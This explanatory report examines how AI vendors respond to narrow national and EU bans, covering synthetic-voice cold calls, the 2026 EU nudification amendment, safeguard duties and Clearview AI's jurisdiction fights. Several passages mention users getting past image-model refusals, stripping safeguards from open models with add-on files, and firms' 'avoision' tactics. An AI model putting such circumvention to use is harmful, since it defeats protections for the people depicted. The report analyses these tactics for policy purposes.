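# National bans on single AI uses and how AI vendors respond to them

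## What a ban on one AI use asks of a vendor

A narrow ban on artificial intelligence is a law or order that forbids one use, feature or kind of output of AI but leaves the underlying technology legal for other uses. Governments have banned unsolicited phone calls in a synthetic voice, face recognition without consent, and software that makes fake nude images from photographs of people. A company whose product can do the forbidden thing has to decide what to change and where. If it sells in many countries, it may change the product only in the country with the ban or in all of them.

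Suppose a company sells an AI agent that makes phone calls in a human-sounding voice. Dentists use it to confirm appointments, and sales teams use it to call strangers about solar panels. The company has customers in thirty countries, one of which bans unsolicited calls in a synthetic voice. That country still allows synthetic voices in audiobooks, the language model that generates the agent's replies, and reminder calls to patients who asked for them.

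The company is invented, but the law resembles real ones. France's ban on unsolicited telemarketing calls, which is not specific to AI, took effect in August 2026, according to ABC News's *France is banning unsolicited telemarketing calls starting next week* (2026). In the United States, a 2024 federal ruling brought AI-generated voices under an older statute. That statute forbids artificial-voice calls to homes without the called person's prior consent, with some exceptions, according to Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024).

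### From the model to the person who answers

Several businesses are involved in an AI phone call. The *developer* trains the underlying model. The *vendor* sells the product, whether or not it built the model; in the example, this is the calling company. The *deployer* uses the product; here, that is the solar-panel firm, which decides whom to call and why. An *intermediary* is a company the service depends on, most obviously the phone carrier, but also a web host, an app store or a payment firm. The person affected is whoever answers the phone.

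The *ElevenAgents Terms*, which ElevenLabs updated in October 2026, show how these parties are connected. ElevenLabs sells synthetic voices and a platform for building calling agents, and the terms cover the platform. The language model may come from ElevenLabs, from the customer, or from an outside provider whose own terms then bind the customer directly. A telecoms company, arranged by either the customer or ElevenLabs, carries the calls. The customer builds the agent and is responsible for everything that happens between the agent and the people it talks to, who need not have signed anything.

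One firm can also have several of these roles. Google offers a service that calls shops and restaurants to book a table or check a price for someone using its search engine or maps. Google both supplies the product and places the calls, so a law aimed at vendors and a law aimed at callers would both apply to it.

The EU's AI Act divides the parties a little differently. Under its definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, so the term covers both the developer and the vendor. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act also counts product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives as operators. A carrier that only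 connects the call fits none of these categories, so a government that wants carriers to do the blocking would probably have to use telecoms law. The person on the other end of the line has no role either, since "affected persons" are not actors within the meaning of the Act, according to the Austrian regulator RTR's overview *Actors*.

A legislature can address its ban to any link in this chain, and the choice changes what the calling company has to do.

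The most direct version forbids the deployer to place the call, so the solar-panel firm breaks the law if it rings a stranger. The vendor may break it too, even if its tool has lawful uses. The American statute applies to whoever "initiates" a call. According to the National Law Review, the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, has long read that word to include a party so involved in the calling that it should count as responsible. That may include a vendor whose software chooses when to call, dials the number and does the talking.

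A ban addressed to the vendor would forbid offering the feature at all. A ban addressed to the developer would have to forbid supplying a voice model that can make such calls, and it is hard to see how anyone would write that without also affecting audiobooks. A ban addressed to carriers would order them to refuse the traffic. Carriers already have some practice at this. Twilio, a company that connects software to phone networks, warns customers in its voice policy that carriers may cut them off if large numbers of their calls go unanswered or their average call is very short. Nobody would forbid people to answer the phone, but the law can allow the calls only if the people called consent. With other products, such as a chatbot, a government can forbid its residents to use the product.

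No link in the supply chain is ideal, because different parties hold the knowledge and the control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply chain that no single entity fully controls, in which users best understand what they are using the system for but may know little about its flaws. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, similarly find that model providers have the expertise and money, while businesses further down the chain know the setting. They argue that some safeguards, such as preventing the model from generating prohibited content, work better inside the model than in dozens of products built on it. Consent to a phone call is different, because the developer cannot tell from the audio whether the person agreed to be called, and the carrier sees only call volumes and durations. Only the firm that holds the contact list is likely to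 know, and it also has the strongest reason not to check carefully.

### Six ways to respond

*Local compliance* means removing or changing the feature only where the ban applies. The calling company could refuse to dial numbers with the country's prefix, or dial them only when the person's consent is on file, and leave its service in the other twenty-nine countries unchanged. Such a limit, whether technical or contractual, is called a geofence. Geofencing calls is more complicated because the customer and the person called may be in different countries. Twilio's policy holds customers to the rules of the countries where they use its service, wherever they are based. The marketing-software firm HighLevel sets a cruder limit, allowing only calls within the same country, according to its help page *Voice AI Outbound Calling*. An earlier HighLevel launch note restricted AI calls to United States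 numbers between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. in the recipient's time zone. The AI developer OpenAI also limits access to a list of supported countries, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models.

*Global compliance* means removing or changing the feature everywhere, although only some places require it. The company might drop cold calling from the product, or have every agent in all thirty countries announce that it is a machine. ElevenLabs' terms require every customer to tell people that they are dealing with AI before the interaction starts, even where no law requires it. The terms give no reason for the rule, and ElevenLabs may have found one clause easier to write than many. Whether a vendor prefers one version or several depends largely on the cost of separation, which is the cost of building, running and defending different versions for different places.

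*Passing on the duty* leaves the feature in place and makes customers promise by contract to use it lawfully. This takes the least engineering, and vendors of calling software do it openly. ElevenLabs makes its customers "solely responsible" for working out which telecoms laws apply to them. They must obtain any consent the law requires before an outbound call, keep proof of it for at least five years, and reimburse ElevenLabs for any fine a regulator or carrier imposes on it because of their calls. The *Terms of Service* of LiveKit, another voice-agent company, likewise make the customer responsible for all required notices and consents. HighLevel's software does not check for consent before it dials.

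Vendors that make customers responsible for consent may be avoiding responsibility themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end-users, which can go badly when the responsible party lacks practical control. This criticism applies less to consent, since the caller is better placed than the vendor to know who agreed, and more to measures the vendor could easily take itself, such as capping the number of calls or building in the opt-out. A contract also does little to restrain a customer who signed it intending to break it.

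*Withdrawal* means ending the whole service in the country with the ban. This stops the banned cold calls, but also lawful calls such as the dentist's reminders. (The AI Act uses the word more broadly, for any measure that keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.) A narrow ban doesn't require withdrawal, but a vendor might still choose it if the country is small, if the line between lawful and unlawful calls is unclear, or if the fines are so large that a few mistakes would wipe out the profit.

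*Relocation* means moving the company, its servers or its legal seat out of the regulator's reach while still serving the same users. The calling company might close its local office and run its software from abroad, but keep calling the same numbers. Whether this is lawful depends on how the ban defines its reach. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Its hypothesized methods under the AI Act include placing servers abroad and inserting a person or ordinary software between the AI's output and the European user. These hypotheses rest mostly on analogies from other fields of law, because the Act was too new for much evidence of how firms behave under it. If a ban covers every call received in the country, moving the servers makes the company harder to catch but doesn't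 change its legal position.

A company that *ignores the law* changes nothing, moves nothing, and bets that no one will take action against it or that the fine will be smaller than the sales. The person who answers the call can't distinguish this from relocation. The two differ in whether the company has a legal argument and in what a regulator could seize if that argument failed.

Vendors combine these responses. In its terms, ElevenLabs passes the duty to customers, imposes one disclosure rule on all of them, and reserves the right to restrict particular models based on where the customer or the person talking to the agent is located.

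### Fewer calls at home, or a slower spread abroad

People who argue about whether narrow bans "work" often mean different things by the word. Some mean that a ban reduces the forbidden use in the country that passed it, while others mean that it slows the spread of the underlying ability worldwide. The calling company could comply perfectly, and unsolicited AI calls in the country could fall to nearly nothing, while the number of people elsewhere able to make such calls doubled in the same year. That result would satisfy a legislature that wanted fewer unwanted calls, but not someone who hoped the ban would hold back AI.

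A *frontier capability* is an ability found at first only in the most advanced AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier AI in its glossary as particularly capable AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced, and the AI Act uses a similar term, "high-impact capabilities". Both definitions change as the technology advances, so an ability can stop being a frontier capability when better models arrive and more people can build the old ones. A small business can now rent AI that holds a phone conversation in a convincing voice, so the running example is a better guide to controlling a use than to controlling a frontier capability.

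*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability to more developers, products and users. It is wider than adoption, which Bengio and colleagues define as people or organisations starting to use a technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes one mechanism behind diffusion. As methods improve, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford that level (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys a better model (the performance effect). Together, these effects mean that the biggest spender reaches a new capability first and smaller ones follow as the price falls. This mechanism does not depend on whether one country out of thirty allows cold calls. A ban could still affect diffusion indirectly, if it cost developers enough revenue to shrink their budgets or led them to leave the ability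 out of their models, but that claim would need evidence.

Diffusion is hardest to undo with an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model, and its fixes reach only those who choose to install them. If the voice model inside the calling product were open-weight, the solar-panel firm could download it and run the calls itself after the vendor withdrew from the country. The firm would still need a phone line, so a ban enforced through carriers might still work when a ban on vendors no longer did. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run or adapt, so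 mainly well-resourced actors could misuse them.

Of the six responses, only global compliance is sure to change the product in the other twenty-nine countries, and even then the developer's model may be unchanged and available to other vendors. This is partly because narrow bans usually address the firms that build applications, not the developer of the underlying model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a game-theoretic study, distinguishes between these two groups and warns that enforcement against individual application developers might miss the large firms with the most influence over the technology's direction. This is an objection to a narrow ban only if the ban was meant to change that direction.

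### Why states and cities count as evidence

Some of the best evidence on how vendors respond comes from American states and cities. A state with its own law poses the same problem for a calling company as a country with its own law, because a single product has to work under different rules inside and outside the border. Google's automated calls to businesses are available only in the United States, in every state except Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Google's current help page gives no reason for these exclusions. When an earlier version of the service excluded those five states as well as Kentucky and Texas, a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2019) that the company wanted to respect local and state laws. Vendors also warn their customers about differences in state law. ElevenLabs' *TCPA Compliance*, a guide to the federal statute on automated calls, cautions that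 many states have their own rules, which may be stricter.

When a vendor treats two states differently, a difference in their laws is a more likely explanation than it would be for two countries, because states share a language, a currency and a federal legal system. The largest states are also bigger markets than most countries.

The comparison has limits. Area codes don't reliably show where a mobile phone's owner lives, so state borders are harder to build into calling software than national ones, and city borders are harder still. Federal law can also override a state law. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a bill in Congress that would override state AI laws for three years. The dispute continued in late November, and the privacy group EPIC opposed each federal attempt, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy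 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A vendor facing a state ban can therefore put off the expensive rebuild and hope that federal action makes it unnecessary. A vendor facing a national ban can rarely hope for that outside the European Union, whose members are also subject to EU law.

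## What exactly is forbidden: an act, a product or an ability

Two bans aimed at the same harm can place different burdens on a vendor. Suppose a government wants to stop pupils from turning classmates' photographs into realistic nudes. It could punish the pupil who makes the picture, the company that sells an app for that purpose, or the company whose general image generator will make such a picture on request. It could also order internet providers to block a particular website. The European Union combined most of these approaches in an amendment to its AI Act that began to apply on 2 December 2026.

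### Five ways to write the ban

An *act ban* forbids people to do something, such as make a certain kind of picture. Nobody else has to change anything, so the app that makes the picture can stay on sale with the same model inside. Much criminal law works this way. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a critique on a digital-rights site, writes that someone who makes such images at home in Sweden could face charges such as breach of privacy or defamation. Alexandersson expects the police to act when the images spread, when a victim reports them, or when another investigation turns them up.

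A *consent rule* forbids the act only if the person affected has not agreed to it, as American law does for artificial-voice calls. The user has to get permission and would be wise to keep proof. The vendor does not have to change anything unless the law also makes it responsible for checking for consent.

A *purpose ban* forbids the sale of a product made for the forbidden use. The vendor of a "nudify" app has to take it off the market, but the vendor of an ordinary photo editor can keep selling it. The EU is preparing such a ban in its criminal law. A provisional agreement of June 2026 covers AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from INHOPE, a network of reporting hotlines. The obvious way to evade a purpose ban is to stop advertising the purpose. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and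 Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes a range of products, from apps that openly advertise sexualised images of real people to general face-swapping apps that users can misuse. A vendor of the openly advertised kind could rewrite its website to present its product as a general face-swapping app.

A *safeguards duty* forbids the sale of any system that can readily perform the forbidden act and lacks protection against it. The vendor of a general product must then filter requests, train the model to refuse forbidden ones or watch for abuse, even if it never wanted that use. It must also fix the gaps that users find. If it rents the model from another company, it may need that company's help.

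A *block* is an order to cut off a named service. Intermediaries such as app stores, search engines and network operators do most of the work, and the service itself has to change only if it wants to return. The regulator doesn't have to define a forbidden technology, but users lose the service's lawful functions too, and a copy under another name stays available until the next order. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexualised deepfakes of politicians, recommends that search engines remove every result for a domain once authorities have seized it. It also recommends that the EU's ban cover "gateway" sites, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudify tool. A gateway page generates no images itself, so a ban on AI systems does not obviously apply to it.

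### The practices banned in 2025

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU considers unacceptable. The original eight prohibitions, which took effect on 2 February 2025, include social scoring, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and most real-time biometric identification by police in public places. Two of the others distinguish precisely between a use and the technology behind it.

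Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Emotion recognition software infers people's feelings from their faces, voices or other bodily data. A call centre therefore may not use it to detect anger in its own agents' voices. If the same software analyses only customers' voices, this prohibition does not apply, although other parts of the Act may.

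The other concerns the untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV footage, which BABL AI's *EU Releases Draft Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under AI Act* lists among the banned practices. "Untargeted" means the software collects faces in bulk, without looking for anyone in particular. The prohibition covers AI systems that build or enlarge a face-recognition database this way. It restricts how a company gets its data, so a vendor can keep its matching software if it gets the pictures another way.

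Both prohibitions cover the use itself and the supply of systems for that use. Their text does not explicitly require safeguards in general-purpose products. A general model that can guess a speaker's mood does not break the rule just by having that ability.

The Commission issued its draft guidelines on these practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions took effect, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). The guidelines are not binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what Article 5 means, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*.

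### The additions of 2026

Members of the European Parliament began the push for a ban on nudify tools. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), a German guide to the new rules, attributes the largest wave of public attention to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Early in 2026, Grok's users made large numbers of sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent. Parliament approved the ban in June as part of a larger package, by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

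The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5. Point (ba) forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems that create or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or showing such a person in sexually explicit activities. The ban does not apply if the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to the particular generation or manipulation, so agreeing to pose for a photograph is not enough.

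The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose but create no duties, further narrow what is forbidden. A believable body counts as realistic even in an absurd setting, but a cartoon does not. Clothes-fitting apps remain lawful if they expose no intimate parts. Brightening an existing intimate picture or changing its background also remains lawful, because neither edit reveals more of the body.

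Point (bb) applies the same three prohibitions to systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Consent is irrelevant, and the ban covers wholly synthetic material. The only exception is where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which can cover police investigations and authorised testing of AI systems. The testing exception matters to vendors because they can hardly show that their safeguards work unless someone tries to defeat them. Since the defence comes from national law, a vendor would be wise to check which countries its testers work in.

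Paragraph 1a divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider (a developer or vendor) breaks the rule if the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. A provider also breaks it if the system's design or abilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Someone who gets a forbidden image by accident, or who uses a poorly protected generator to draw landscapes, has not broken it.

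Point (ba) and paragraph 1a contain a ban on an act, a consent rule, a ban based on purpose and a duty to have safeguards. Regulators can also order a system off the market, which resembles a block, although the order goes to the provider.

Whether the act ban reaches private individuals is less certain. Alexandersson and Stanciuc both write that it does, but paragraph 1a refers to "the deployer", a term that excludes personal, non-professional use. On that reading, a teenager making images at home would fall under national criminal law, and the AI Act would mainly apply to businesses and other organisations. Alexandersson also expects national criminal law to handle most private cases.

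The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudify site with €1 million in yearly sales would risk at most €70,000, while a company with €10 billion would risk up to €700 million. A small site that earns well from the banned use might treat the fine as a business cost and worry more about an order to leave the market. People can also enforce the ban directly in court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

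### Three hard cases

The first case is a general image model that can produce the forbidden pictures but is not sold for that purpose. An act ban and a consent rule apply only to the model's users, and a purpose ban does not cover it. A block would stop the pictures along with everything else the model does. Of the five forms, only the safeguards duty requires the vendor to change the product but lets it stay on sale. Köver notes that the EU's ban extends to general generators and chatbots for this reason, and that it applies to the part of the system that produces the forbidden content. The vendor of a chatbot with a faulty image tool could switch off the tool and let the chatbot keep answering questions.

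The provider's duty depends on how much work a user has to do. If typing a sentence is enough, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible. If the user has to retrain the model on a new collection of pictures, that is probably a "significant technical modification", and responsibility for the result passes from the original provider to whoever made the change. Köver writes that a modified open model, such as one with its safeguards removed, counts as a new system, and whoever modified it is liable. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had asked for that rule in April.

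Small add-on files that adjust a model's behaviour, which anyone can download and attach in minutes, fall between these two situations. Alexandersson regards a person who makes such a file for digitally undressing people as the provider of a forbidden system. The developer of the base model is still in an awkward position, because the amendment does not define a "significant" modification. Attaching the file may change the model significantly even if thousands of people can do it without any skill.

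A model that refuses 99.9% of forbidden requests still produces a thousand forbidden images if it receives a million such requests in a month. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" this outcome, and on a strict reading perhaps no general image generator would pass. Köver points out that OpenAI and Google block prompts for nude pictures of people and that users can get around the blocks. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, who support the ban, concede that nobody can guarantee a safeguard against circumvention. They argued that the law should spare systems whose safeguards users can bypass only with considerable effort.

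The recitals soften the wording in roughly that direction. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. Much then depends on how quickly a vendor meets its duty to correct misuse. A vendor that closes a loophole soon after users publish it on a forum has a reasonable defence, but one that leaves it open for months will find it hard to deny that the outcome was reproducible.

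Features that are lawful with consent are a harder problem, because the vendor cannot verify that consent. An adult may want realistic nude images of themselves, or a couple may agree to make them together. The software receives the same kind of photograph whether or not the person in it agreed. Alexandersson objects that a tool can hardly detect whether consent exists. A checkbox confirming consent doesn't help much, because the person ticking it may be the abuser.

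The European Union expects providers of systems intended to make intimate images to build in reliable ways to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent, while respecting data-protection law. A vendor might require a live selfie that matches the photograph. This would show that the depicted person was present, but not that they were free from pressure, and the vendor would then hold sensitive face data. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted a broader rule requiring consent whenever tools for editing pictures, video and sound depict real people, with exceptions for art and satire. For a vendor of a general image generator, the cheapest option is to refuse every realistic nude of an identifiable person, including the lawful ones.

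### How far a safeguards duty reaches into the model

A developer can comply with a ban on an act without changing the model, because the prohibited act happens after the model is released. A duty to provide safeguards covers what the system produces on request, and some ways to control that involve changing the model.

Recital 12 lists many possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, controlling prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Some of these change the model itself and others control how it is used. This difference determines how easily a vendor can confine a measure to one country and whether it still works once someone downloads the model.

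| Safeguard | Where it works | Can the vendor limit it to one country? | After someone downloads the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing nude or abusive images from the training data | Inside the model | Only by training a second model | Stays, though further training can restore the ability |
| Training the model to refuse | Inside the model | Only by keeping a second version | Stays, though further training can remove it |
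| Filtering prompts and finished images | In software around the model | Yes | The user can leave it out |
| Watching accounts for abuse and handling complaints | In the vendor's service | Yes | Disappears |

The same sentence in Article 5 can require different measures depending on how a vendor releases its model. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers may be able to comply entirely with filters and account checks, without changing the model. A vendor that releases open weights can include a filter, but users can delete it, so more durable protection has to come from training.

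It is also unclear whether Article 5 bans sharing bare model weights. Alexandersson notes that the Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not cover prohibited practices, but Article 5 applies to AI systems, and a file of weights is not obviously a system. Recital 12 shows that the legislators had open releases in mind, since it makes the duty to correct misuse depend on what is reasonable for the system, including how the provider released it. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann want safeguards both in the underlying models and at the prompt, but they also want to protect open-source providers who take reasonable precautions from liability for other people's misuse.

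Supporters and critics of the ban agree that it intervenes earlier than previous law did. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on it, welcomed it for stopping the images "at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Alexandersson finds it remarkable that the EU now regulates the technology's ability to create content as well as the spread of that content. Recital 12 appears to contradict this, because it states that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images. Both descriptions are partly right. A laboratory may build a model that can draw any human body, but it may offer that model in Europe only with adequate protection. If it wants to publish the weights, it may have to weaken the ability itself, and a model trained without nudity may also be worse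 at lawful tasks such as anatomical illustration.

### The argument over "reasonable and adequate"

Article 5 does not define the safeguards on which a provider's liability depends. It sets no maximum failure rate and prescribes no test. A vendor could install filters and train its model to refuse, and a regulator could still find those measures inadequate. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and invited comments until 8 January 2027, so vendors had to comply before they could read the final version.

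The legislators had a practical reason to avoid a fixed technical standard. Users keep finding new ways around safeguards, and developers keep improving the safeguards. A rule that required a particular list of blocked words would stop working once users learned to describe the same picture in other words, and it would give vendors a reason to install the list and do nothing more. Because the recital refers to the state of the art, the standard can rise without a new vote in Parliament. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also want providers to review their safeguards continuously and expand them where necessary, although they called for the law to specify clearly which systems it covers.

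This is a good argument against writing a particular filter into the law, but a weaker one against giving vendors a measurable target. A regulator could publish a set of test requests, state what share a system must refuse, and revise both every year. The Commission's guidelines could set such a target, although a court would not have to follow them.

Until someone sets such a target, the practices of the largest developers will probably serve as the state of the art, because regulators can see them and smaller vendors can copy them. Alexandersson expects companies to block too much rather than risk an enormous fine. They would probably first block the lawful uses closest to what is banned, such as medical simulations and images that adults make of themselves.

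## Whom a national ban can reach

The European Union can fine a nudify site run from another continent, but it may never collect the money. A government that wants to bind a foreign vendor needs both the legal authority to make rules for it (*prescriptive jurisdiction*) and a practical means of making it obey (*enforcement jurisdiction*). A legislature can extend its rules abroad by saying so in a statute. Enforcing them is harder, because a country's police and bailiffs cannot work in another country without its agreement.

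### Legal grounds for regulating a foreign company

Many laws apply to a foreign company because it serves people in the country. For example, Article 3 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers companies with an establishment in the EU. It also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, even for free, or that monitor how people there behave. The GDPR therefore applies to an American shop that markets to customers in Lyon, and to an American advertising firm that tracks what people in Lyon read online. Britain kept nearly the same rules after it left the EU.

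Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and to deployers located in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers abroad if their system's output is used in the EU. Without this last rule, a firm could run forbidden software abroad and use the results in the EU. Suppose a German employer sends job applications to a contractor in India, which ranks them with AI and emails back the ranking. The software runs only in India, but the Act applies because the employer uses the ranking in Germany.

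Governments also regulate conduct abroad because it affects people at home. Canadian courts ask whether the company has a "real and substantial connection" to the province that wants to regulate it. In *Sharp* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada let Québec's securities regulator pursue people outside the province over an alleged share-price scheme that affected Québec investors. *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (Iyer, 2026) explains that the connection need not be the strongest one, so several governments can regulate the same conduct. A company that collects data from the whole internet may therefore have to follow the privacy laws of dozens of countries.

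### What makes a company obey

A regulator's leverage over a company depends on what the company has, or wants, in the country. The table compares a large AI laboratory that sells openly with a website whose owner is unknown.

| What the regulator can use | Against a large AI laboratory | Against an anonymous website |
|---|---|---|
| Local assets | It can seize bank balances, or money that local customers owe, to cover an unpaid fine | It has nothing to seize |
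| Local staff | It can question employees and, under some laws, seek penalties against managers | It has nobody to question |
| Local customers | It can forbid firms and public bodies to use the product, which costs the laboratory revenue | It can punish the users it manages to identify |
| A licence | It can withhold an approval that the laboratory needs, for example to sell AI as a medical device | The site never applied for one |
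| An intermediary | It can order an app store or web host to drop the product, though a fine may be enough | It can order search engines, payment firms or network operators to cut the site off, which may be its only option |

Experts told the Greek newsroom Solomon that the EU had held Google, Amazon and Meta to account in several high-profile cases because those companies have an established presence there. A fine of any size would have no effect on the face-search sites that Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) also describes, which operate anonymously, take payment in cryptocurrency and use hosts in places such as Belize.

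An intermediary can help only if it has a reason to obey. In a British Columbia lawsuit called *Equustek*, a company accused some online sellers of passing off its products as their own, and the court ordered Google to remove the sellers' websites from its search results. Google was not a party to the lawsuit and had no offices, servers or resident staff in the province, but it sold advertising there. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in 2017 and let it apply worldwide, because most of the sellers' customers were outside Canada. Google had objected that this reasoning would let every country claim power over its search engine. The trial judge replied that this might be so, but attributed it to Google's decision to do business on a global scale.

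### How Clearview AI built its database

The American company Clearview AI shows what happens when a government has the first power but lacks the second. Clearview's software crawls public websites, including social networks, and copies every face it finds along with the address of the page. It converts each face into a set of numbers, called a vector, that describes the face's geometry. When a client uploads a photograph of an unknown person, the system returns the pictures with the most similar vectors and links to the pages where they appeared. *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), a US federal appeals court ruling, notes that those links can reveal the person's name, friends, politics and religion.

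Clearview did not ask the people in its images for consent. According to Iyer, it had more than three billion images by 2017 and 30 billion by 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that the company claimed more than 50 billion on its website in 2024.

A government might want to stop its own police and businesses from searching Clearview's database, or it might want its residents' faces removed from it. Clearview can meet the first demand by refusing local customers, but not the second, because a police force in Texas can still search for someone who lives in Vancouver.

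The AI Act's ban on untargeted face scraping closely describes Clearview's method, but it may not apply to the company. If Clearview scrapes from the United States and sells only to American agencies, its system is not on the EU market and nobody in the EU uses the output. The GDPR is a better fit because it can apply to a company that monitors people in the EU, wherever its customers are.

### The exit from Canada

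Clearview offered its service in Canada from 2019 until July 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine*. It left while the federal privacy commissioner and those of British Columbia, Alberta and Québec were investigating it. In February 2021 they concluded that it had broken the law in all four jurisdictions, and recommended that it stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting face images of people in Canada and delete those it had. Clearview confirmed that it had stopped serving Canadian clients, but called the other two recommendations unjustified and said it could not carry them out in any case.

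British Columbia's commissioner turned the recommendations into a binding order in December 2021. The order prohibits Clearview from offering the service to clients in the province and requires it to make "best efforts" to stop collecting residents' faces without consent and to delete those already collected. The commissioner had noticed that Clearview had agreed, in an Illinois lawsuit, to take steps to stop acquiring the faces of Illinois residents and to block clients from searching for them. Clearview told the commissioner that it could not do the same for British Columbia. Biometric Update reported that the province's Supreme Court called this a "bald assertion" when it upheld the order in December 2024.

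British Columbia's Court of Appeal also ruled against Clearview, in February 2026. Clearview then asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case. According to the court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), the parties finished their written arguments in early June, and there was no decision as of 4 June. Clearview has also challenged the Alberta and Québec orders. The Alberta court has ruled on the merits, but when the Ontario Bar Association reviewed the cases, the Québec court had decided only a request to keep material confidential.

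### The European fines

Campaign groups filed complaints against Clearview in Britain, France, Italy, Greece and Austria in May 2021, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was complying, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI*. The Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. These fines total €95.7 million, and regulators also ordered Clearview to delete Europeans' data.

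Solomon found that Clearview had paid none of the fines by April 2025. The Austrian privacy group noyb said in October 2025 that they were still unpaid (The Star, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025), and there has been no public sign of payment since.

Clearview appears to have no offices, assets or representative in the EU, and no treaty obliges the United States to collect a European regulator's fine. Greece sent its penalty notice through its consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its legal address, but nobody came to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company and did not expect to be paid.

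The regulators have since looked for people and institutions they can reach. Italy sought help from the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview formally, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025). The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face heavy penalties for using the service, and began examining whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. Customers are the easier target. Sweden's privacy regulator had already ruled in 2021 that the Swedish police used Clearview illegally, Fortune (2021) reported, and it needed no cooperation from the company to do so. (Clearview said that it had never had a contract with an EU customer, which could be true if the police used a free trial.)

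In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI with Austrian prosecutors. Clearview's managers could face prison if the case succeeds, according to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. A manager facing a European arrest warrant would have a personal reason to settle, even if the company had none. No outcome appears to be public yet.

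### The argument over jurisdiction

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal found Clearview's activities to be within the GDPR's territorial scope (Article 3) but outside the subject matter it covers (Article 2).

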